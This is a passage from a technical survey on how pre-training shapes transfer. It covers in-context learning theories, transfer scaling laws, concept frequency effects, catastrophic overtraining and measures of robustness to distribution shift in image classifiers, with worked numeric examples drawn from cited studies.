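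*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that such adaptation to swapped and meaningless labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. Whether it is depends on the model's initial odds. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against the reversed task, and each swapped example favours that task by 4 to 1. Ten examples bring the odds to about even, because 4¹⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a few more make the reversed task much more likely. Lu and colleagues gave 16 examples per class, so under this theory a small model that ignored them must have started with much longer odds against the reversed task, or learned much less from each example. Nobody measured these initial odds beforehand. If researchers can choose them after seeing the result, the theory fits whether or not a model adapts, so the swapped labels are weak evidence for it.

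### Selecting a known function or forming a new one

The networks that failed on unseen concepts were small and trained on artificial text. When a model is trained on much of the web, researchers can't easily establish that a task is absent from its training data, so they invent unusual tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used off-by-one addition, in which 2 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 4 is 8. The models could not simply copy the test answers from the prompt. All the models tested did better with more examples, and Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Phi-4 with 14 billion were nearly perfect after eight examples.

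Addition and adding one both appear in the training data, so the prompt probably supplied their combination. Xie and colleagues had suggested that recombining known operations might let a model handle some unseen concepts. Theoretical work also allows that a model may do more than select among concepts it has already learned. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a study in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor even for classes of functions absent from their pre-training.

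The evidence from inside the models is mixed. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that would make a second copy of a model perform the task without the full prompt. These vectors did condense the evidence from additional examples, as a Bayesian account predicts. However, they appeared only at certain tokens, while a simpler signal of the general type of task was present throughout the prompt, so the model doesn't seem to carry a single belief that it updates at every word.

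A model can also represent something new without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models with publicly available weights on new meanings defined in the prompt. The models encoded these meanings in their internal features but had trouble using them, even to predict the next token. *CL-bench* (2026) posed 1,899 tasks that require knowledge found only in the accompanying text. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. This score does not show whether the model failed to take in the new knowledge or to apply it, but the first study suggests that applying it is at least part of the difficulty.

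Selection explains much of in-context learning, but strict selection from a fixed list does not easily account for off-by-one addition. The recent results fit better with the view that models recombine familiar operations quite well but are much less reliable with meanings and rules that are new to them.

### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Both theories treat the model as a set of predicted probabilities, so two models that predict equally well should be equally useful. Experiments by Xie and colleagues cast doubt on this. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%, though the uncertainty ranges of those accuracies overlap. A clearer case was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one at a time. Its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but its accuracy was higher, at 95.8%.

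In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in masked words, as BERT does, in artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. From these they worked out the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for text generated from a random grammar. They then tested the models on later tasks, which used a linear probe to identify hidden grammatical symbols in a sentence.

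| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities used as features | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and nearly the same loss, but their scores differed by about 7 points on each task. The last row is a hypothetical model whose features are the true probabilities, so it predicts perfectly, but it transfers worst. Although this is consistent with the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, which guarantees only the performance that the true probabilities allow, it shows that their premise cannot fully explain the success of ordinary models, whose features scored nearly 19 points higher on task A than the true probabilities did.

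Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling also improved transfer, as did using a larger model with the same loss. Liu and colleagues attribute all three effects to flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it. They measured flatness by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, so a lower sum means a flatter minimum. On a third task, the ordinary model had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained to transfer badly had a sum of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

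Training can favour flat minima because even a perfect model cannot predict a missing word with certainty. Each batch of text therefore keeps changing the weights slightly after the loss has reached its minimum, and Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these changes move the weights towards flatter regions. The proof is for plain stochastic gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a different training algorithm.

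A toy language of brackets shows why flatness might matter. Every string has as many left brackets as right ones, and the model must predict a masked bracket. It can compare the two counts, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods predict perfectly, but only the first yields a feature useful for measuring the imbalance in other strings. For a one-layer network, Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution is the one that compares the counts.

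Outside this toy language, the link between flatness and transfer is only a correlation. Liu and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on a real corpus because training a model to nearly the lowest possible loss on one took too much computation. In the grammar experiments, the later tasks used text from the same source as pre-training, so the results do not show which of two equally good predictors would perform better under a distribution shift.

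## How transfer depends on the amount and content of pre-training data

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) measures the benefit of pre-training by the amount of task data it replaces. The researchers pre-trained language models of many sizes on 24 billion characters of English text and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. If a pre-trained model is fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python, and a model without pre-training needs 51 million to reach the same loss, then pre-training has replaced 50 million characters. The researchers call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T.

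### A power law and its successor

When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters used in fine-tuning and N is the number of model parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β about 774, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters, or 470 times the Python used. The measured curves gave a ratio closer to 1,000, so the formula is off by about a factor of two here. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only by half, to 215 million characters, which is 72 times the Python used. Pre-training therefore multiplies a small data set much more than a large one. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T about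 as much as using a hundred times more Python.

The content of the pre-training data mattered too. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same. In the example, D_T becomes about 546 million characters, nearly four times the value after pre-training on English alone.

Web text contains some Python, which could have explained part of the benefit. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of their text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues tested this explanation by adding another 0.3% of Python to the pre-training text. If hidden Python had explained the whole benefit, the effective amount of Python data would have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English.

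When there was plenty of Python data for fine-tuning, pre-training made the smallest models perform worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, but they had not tuned the fine-tuning settings and thought better ones might prevent it.

The law is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one target language, and it has no term for the amount of pre-training text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added that term, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters from the open Pythia family:

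loss = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

In this formula, p is the number of pre-training tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the task data. More pre-training shrinks the first term in the brackets but does not change G, the transfer gap. Once the first term is much smaller than G, only more fine-tuning data noticeably reduces the loss. This law is more complete than the 2021 one but not settled, because other formulas might fit better, according to the study.

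### How much unlabelled data is enough

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, derived a similar limit mathematically. In their setting, a model learns features from m unlabelled samples, and a linear regression on those fixed features then uses n labelled examples. The excess error is the squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels, whose variance is σ². When both data sets are large, the excess error is approximately

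σ²·d_eff/n + V/m.

The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating d_eff regression weights from n noisy labels. The second is the cost of imperfect features, and V is larger when small errors in the features matter more for the task. (V is random, because it depends on which unlabelled samples the model happened to see.) Someone who skips pre-training and learns everything from the labelled examples has an excess error of about σ²·d_base/n instead, where d_base counts the parameters that this larger problem effectively involves. Comparing the two averages shows that pre-training wins when

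m/n > E[V] / (σ²·(d_base − d_eff)).

One of Tinati and Tu's examples uses a linear version of the spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues. With ten input dimensions, two learned features and σ² = 1, their formula gives an average V of 132, while d_base is 10 and d_eff is 2. The threshold is 132/8, or 16.5 unlabelled samples per label. With 100 labelled examples, the excess errors are as follows:

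| Unlabelled samples | Excess error |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.100 |
| 1,650 | 0.100 |
| 13,200 | 0.030 |
| 132,000 | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 |

Beyond 132,000 samples, unlimited unlabelled data would reduce the error by only about 5%, whereas 100 more labels would nearly halve it. If d_base equals d_eff, pre-training gives no benefit at any ratio, because the learned features only restate the original problem.

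The theory assumes that unlimited pre-training would produce features that fit the task perfectly. If the features omit part of the task, which happens when the captured energy B from the theory of stable patterns is too low, a further error remains that neither more pre-training data nor more task data removes. The theory also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the features. In the 2024 law, more task data reduces the error left by short pre-training, but in Tinati and Tu's formula the V/m term does not depend on the number of labels.

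### From loss on one text to loss on another

Two data sets of equal size can prepare a model for different tasks. One way to see this is to plot a model's loss on one data set against its loss on another. Both losses usually fall during training, and the model moves along a curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that a shifted power law describes these curves well:

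L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two data sets, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach. K and κ come from fitting the curve.

The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training) and changed one factor at a time. They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. The training corpora were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and The Pile (a mixed collection, here without its copyrighted parts). Task loss measures how well a model predicts the correct answer to a question, and lower is better. In HellaSwag, models complete descriptions of everyday situations, and in MMLU they answer exam questions. The following results are for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens.

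| Training data | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

The models trained on The Pile and on C4 predict FineWeb-Edu about equally well, but those trained on C4 are better at HellaSwag and worse at MMLU, whichever architecture they use. Changing the architecture shifted the curves only slightly, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. A larger model moves further along the same curve. Earlier work on image models also found that training data mattered more than design.

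These curves predict loss, and a model can follow them without reaching useful accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Some public models were exceptions to the rule about architecture and lay off the curve, possibly because they share weights between their input and output layers. The result also seems to conflict with the grammar experiments of Liu and colleagues, but one of the two models that predicted equally well in those experiments had undergone training designed to spoil transfer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only common designs and settings, which may all lead to similar solutions.

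### How often a concept appears

If the corpus matters this much, a model's performance on a subject might depend on how often the subject appears in the corpus. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this on 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation data sets, including objects such as "goldfish" and actions such as "brushing teeth". For each concept, they counted the captioned images in five training sets, of 3 million to 400 million images each, where the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the models' performance.

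Zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of it in the pre-training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, for instance, the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples and the 10 after that another 90,000. Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly occurred relative to the size of the data sets. Switching to a different web data set would not help much, because largely the same concepts were rare in all of them.

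A common concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. To check, the researchers used a CLIP model whose training set had been cut from 200 million images to 150 million by removing those most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

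The test set *Let It Wag!* covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for more capable models, with accuracy on the rare concepts rising about 1.6 points for each additional point on ImageNet.

The evidence for the trend compares different concepts within the same training set. A wormsnake may be harder to recognise than a goldfish no matter how many pictures of it a model has seen. The trend therefore does not show how quickly accuracy on wormsnakes would rise if the training set included more pictures of them.

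The need for exponentially more data would matter less if a model could combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image. It did almost as well on these new combinations as on known ones, and its success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies in the training data. For one object seen 100 times and another seen a million times, that mean is 10,000. Adding 900 examples of the rare object would raise it as much as adding 9 million of the common one, so the researchers recommend balancing the data.

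*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images of paired concepts. The more often two concepts appeared together in the training captions, relative to chance, the more accurate CLIP tended to be, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%.

Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a search as successful if the right item was among the first ten results, which CLIP might manage by recognising the objects separately. The synthetic test required it to name one object correctly in an unusual combination. Some of the "new" combinations were also only partly new, because each pair of objects in a photograph of three could have appeared in training. CLIP can evidently recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but probably less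 reliably than the retrieval results alone suggest.

### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

All the laws so far imply that more pre-training data helps, or at worst stops helping, except for the ossification of very small models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which more data did harm. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a data set of helpful and harmless answers, the 3-trillion checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion one on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge tests, which put it roughly level with the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens.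 They chose the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each checkpoint.

The study calls this effect catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. If the decline depends on this ratio, which the study does not establish, the larger model would need well over 15 trillion tokens to show it.

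Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pre-training continues. They trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the improvement from further training outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

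The mechanism is easier to follow in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise in the weights then disturbs that feature and raises the loss by c·s, where c depends on the noise level and the size of the network. The loss therefore changes by (c − s)·s. With c = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Late in training, only weak features remain, and learning each of them raises the loss.

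In the published OLMo run, the learning rate fell as training went on, so later checkpoints had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the lower learning rate is the real reason later checkpoints lose more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Large steps cannot settle in a sharp valley of the loss. For plain gradient descent, training keeps the sharpness near 2 divided by the learning rate, so a rate ten times lower permits valleys ten times sharper. Fine-tuning then does more damage to the earlier abilities of a model in a sharper valley. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that this rule holds for large language models, because developers train them with different algorithms.

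The small models of Springer and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this explanation. All of them finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, so the two explanations may be compatible.

If sharpness is the cause, developers could reduce the harm without using less data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a training algorithm that steers the weights toward flatter regions of the loss, and also tested a higher peak learning rate. Both lowered the sharpness in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. The damage from fine-tuning is proportional to this sharpness times the square of the distance moved, so halving the sharpness halves the damage if the distance stays the same. Because this sharpness depends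 on the fine-tuning run as well as on the pre-trained model, a model that is robust to one kind of fine-tuning may still be fragile under another.

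## How robustness to distribution shift is measured

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argued in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy mixes a model's robustness with its general ability. In their example, one image classifier is right on 80% of ordinary test photographs and 75% of photographs from a new source, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new source, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

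*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the images. Larger models in the DeiT3 family lost less accuracy than smaller ones, and they did better on the shifted images because they were better classifiers in general. When the researchers controlled for in-distribution accuracy, larger size no longer went with higher OOD accuracy (the correlation was −0.36).

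### Accuracy on the line

Researchers can control for general ability because in-distribution accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy very closely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first source, tested each on new images from both, and plotted OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. The points often fell close to a straight line, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

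One example compares CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with CIFAR-10.2, a later collection that other researchers assembled in much the same way. Across 1,060 models, the line relating accuracy on the two collections accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, only moved it along the line.

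The line fits much more closely when accuracies are plotted on a stretched scale than as ordinary percentages, which stop at 100. One such scale is the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)) for an accuracy x. The logit makes the step from 98% to 99% about as long as the step from 50% to 67%. Another is the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2.

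### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues had already used such a line as a baseline. The first step is to collect models trained on the reference data without any technique meant to improve robustness. One then measures the two accuracies of each model, converts them to logits and fits a line with slope w and intercept b. For a model with in-distribution accuracy x, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of

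β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is its actual OOD accuracy minus this prediction.

If the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, an in-distribution accuracy of 76% (a logit of 1.15) gives a predicted OOD logit of 0.15, or an accuracy of 53.8%. A model that reaches 65% instead has an effective robustness of about 11 points. For the two classifiers at the start, the same line predicts 59.5% and 76.8%, so the first is 15.5 points above the line and the second is 0.8 points below it.

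A technique can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both test sets. Suppose it lowers a model's in-distribution accuracy from 76% to 65% and its OOD accuracy from 53.8% to 50%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 40.6% for the new model, so its effective robustness is 9.4 points. To account for such losses, Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, τ, as the OOD accuracy with the technique minus the OOD accuracy without it, which is −3.8 points here. They recommended looking for techniques for which both measures are positive.

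Effective and relative robustness differed for adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. One test took sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each set. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points for one common architecture, so the ordinary versions were more accurate even on the worst frames.

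### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models. The rest included 86 models that used a technique to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur or artificial fog, from natural shifts, which use unaltered images from another source.

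One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. People classify the two sets about equally well, so a perfectly robust model should score about the same on both. All the standard models did worse on ImageNetV2, and their results fell almost exactly on the line. The line also fitted well for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

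Robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes did not gain much effective robustness on the new data sets.

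Training on more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but it did not always help. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent, which used Google's JFT-300M collection of 300 million images, scored 1.1 points, which reduced its accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection scored −0.23 points.

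The amount of data alone cannot explain these differences. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Effective robustness also stayed the same when they reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. But these experiments only removed data from ImageNet at random, so they do not show what happens when a larger dataset adds new kinds of images.

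### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offered a simple model of the line. It has two classes of points, each forming a round cloud, and a linear classifier that separates them. The probit of the classifier's accuracy is exactly the distance from the centre of each cloud to the boundary, measured in units of the cloud's spread.

Now let a shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this movement hardly affects the result. What remains is

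probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(in-distribution accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, and one with 97.7% falls to about 91.9%. Every linear classifier lies near the same line, however it was trained, as long as its training data contained no information about the random direction. The typical deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

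That condition suggests that pre-training may lift a model above the line if the pre-training data contain information about the direction of the shift. Results for real pre-trained models were mixed. Models pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but in a test with wildlife cameras at new locations, pre-trained models followed a different line.

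The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. With equal, independent noise in every pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The line accounted for 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original images. The theory covers only linear classifiers and idealised data, so it shows that a line can arise but doesn't explain why so many real data sets produce one.

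### When the line fails

Some shifts have no usable baseline. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumour tissue on slides from a hospital absent from its training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, so subtracting the accuracy predicted by a line from a model's actual accuracy would mean little.

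The way researchers choose test images can also distort the trend. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Fitting a single straight line to both groups would make some models look robust only because of how their ImageNet accuracy compares with that of the ResNet-50.

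Spurious correlations can turn the line into a curve. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied data in which, for example, most cats appear indoors and most dogs outdoors. These typical images formed the majority group, which made up 90% of the training data. The minority group made up the other 10%, while the OOD test contained equal numbers of both. They trained 500 models on each of six data sets. Plotting accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority gave a crescent shape, which bent more when the spurious correlation was stronger.

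Two hypothetical models show what this can do to OOD accuracy:

| | Majority | Minority | In-distribution (90/10) | OOD (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Model B | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69.0% |

Model B relies more on the background, which raises its score on the training mixture but lowers it on the balanced test. Liang and colleagues found ranges in which higher accuracy on the majority consistently went with lower accuracy on the minority. Curvature on ordinary axes does not by itself contradict the earlier results, because a straight line on the probit scale is usually curved when plotted in percentages. A decline cannot be explained by the choice of scale, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the accuracies can turn it into a rise.

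*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong training labels can reverse the positive relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. The researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the correct label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker among models that were trained on noisy labels but had not memorised them all.

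Memorising a wrong label requires a model to use some accidental detail of the image, because the relevant features point to the correct label. These details do little harm on data from the same source. A shift that changes them can be very harmful. For a linear classifier under certain conditions, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the shift turns a correct positive answer into an error with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

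Γ = K(τ′g − C/K)² / (2s²M²).

K is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ′ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The average shift pushes against those weights with strength g, s describes its random variation, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to a positive example. With τ′ = M = s = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 10, the error is guaranteed to be at least about 12% for 25 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100.

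In linear simulations, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy when the labels were noisy. A larger data set with the same rate of label noise contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier picks up more irrelevant features. Collecting more data from the same source therefore does not reliably improve robustness.

A clean upward trend between in-distribution and OOD scores can be misleading if the test shift leaves a spurious cue intact. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) includes an example with coloured digits. Colour is a useful cue to the label in two groups of images, labelled +90% and +80%, but points the other way in a third, labelled −90%. The standard training methods did well on the first two groups and poorly on the third. If a benchmark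 trained on +90% and tested on +80%, a model would score better by using colour, and both scores could rise together. The problem would show up only if the benchmark also tested on a group with the cue reversed.

A close fit therefore shows that OOD accuracy is predictable for the models and shift in question, but not that the benchmark can detect the kind of robustness a user needs. To detect that robustness, the shift has to break the cues that are likely to fail in use, and model accuracies under such a shift may well not fall on a line. Averaging accuracy over groups can also hide the failure. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) measured worst-group accuracy when the relation between a text's source and its label changed. In five runs that differed only in random seed, worst-group accuracy before the change did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it, though five runs are few for estimating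 a correlation.

### Choosing the reference data

Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. This was not a problem when researchers compared models that were all trained on ImageNet. In early evaluations of CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet, researchers still used it as the reference and reported large gains in effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the reference can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The CLIP models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was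 accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

A model can look robust because it scored poorly on the reference data set. Suppose an ImageNet model scores 76% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC, a CLIP model scores 40% on ImageNet and 76% on YFCC, and both score 35% on a third data set. With ImageNet as the reference, the CLIP model loses 5 points and the ImageNet model loses 41, while with YFCC as the reference, the CLIP model loses 41 and the ImageNet model loses 5.

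The solution of Shi and colleagues was to use both references at once. Their baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two in-distribution sets. On the logit scale this is a plane, so they called the pattern accuracy on the plane. With both weights at 0.5 and b = −1, the baseline predicts 34.8% for each of the two models above, and neither has a notable surplus.

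They also trained CLIP models on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a larger web collection. Across four OOD test sets, the average effective robustness of the CLIP models changed as follows:

| CLIP training data | ImageNet as reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The plane also fitted much better. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for only 22% of the variation among the ImageNet and LAION models, compared with 98% for the two accuracies together.

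These CLIP models were among those used to fit the plane, so a closer fit would tend to bring their average surplus towards zero. The stronger evidence comes from models that Shi and colleagues downloaded but did not use in the fit. For public CLIP models trained on LAION, the average surplus fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. It remained at 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the plane did not explain all of the surplus.

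The disappearance of the surplus means that a CLIP model's accuracy on its own kind of training data largely accounts for its accuracy on the new images. One likely reason is that web collections contain many kinds of images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP models trained only on natural images or only on renditions generalised to the other kind about as poorly as ImageNet models. Losing the surplus does not lower CLIP's OOD accuracy, so a user who needs to classify sketches may still be better off with CLIP.

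The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which developers often keep private. It also assumes that the reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD set. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that calling a set of sketches OOD is questionable when the web collection used for training already includes sketches.

### Following individual images

All these measures compare averages, which can hide how many answers change. Suppose a model classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly. After the images are blurred, it gets 150 of those wrong but corrects 100 earlier mistakes. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 250 of its answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

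In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers for each image before and after perturbation. They sorted the images by whether the answer stayed correct, became wrong, became correct, stayed the same wrong answer, or changed from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy drop is the share of images whose answers became wrong minus the share whose answers became correct, so the other three groups do not affect it.

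Even these five counts can miss important changes in which answers a system accepts. Suppose a system accepts only answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.8. For two images, the model gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 before an alteration, and 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards, with the rest going to a single wrong class. If the first image went from 0.9 to 0.6, the system stopped accepting a correct answer for that image. If it went from 0.9 to 0.2, the system replaced an accepted correct answer with an accepted wrong one. In both cases one image stayed correct and one became wrong, so telling the cases apart requires a record of each image's probabilities before and after the alteration.

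Pairing also helped Wei and colleagues decide which images to test under physical conditions. They applied 18 artificial corruptions to each image and averaged the probability the model gave to the correct class. Among images the model had originally classified correctly, they treated those with the lowest averages as the riskiest. They then tested the models on photographs of the same images shown on screens and in prints. Across 44 classifiers and the milder conditions, testing the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. Choosing images by the model's confidence on the originals instead found 58% and 36%.

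Artificial corruptions were therefore useful here for a different purpose from the one Taori and colleagues had tested. Taori and colleagues found them poor at identifying which models would be robust to new data, but here they identified which images a given model was likely to get wrong. The information was specific to each image, since the ranking fell to only slightly better than chance when Wei and colleagues swapped scores between images of the same class. The ranking was also close to chance for the most extreme print conditions. It requires correct labels and applies to new photographs of known images, so it does not predict accuracy on an unfamiliar collection.

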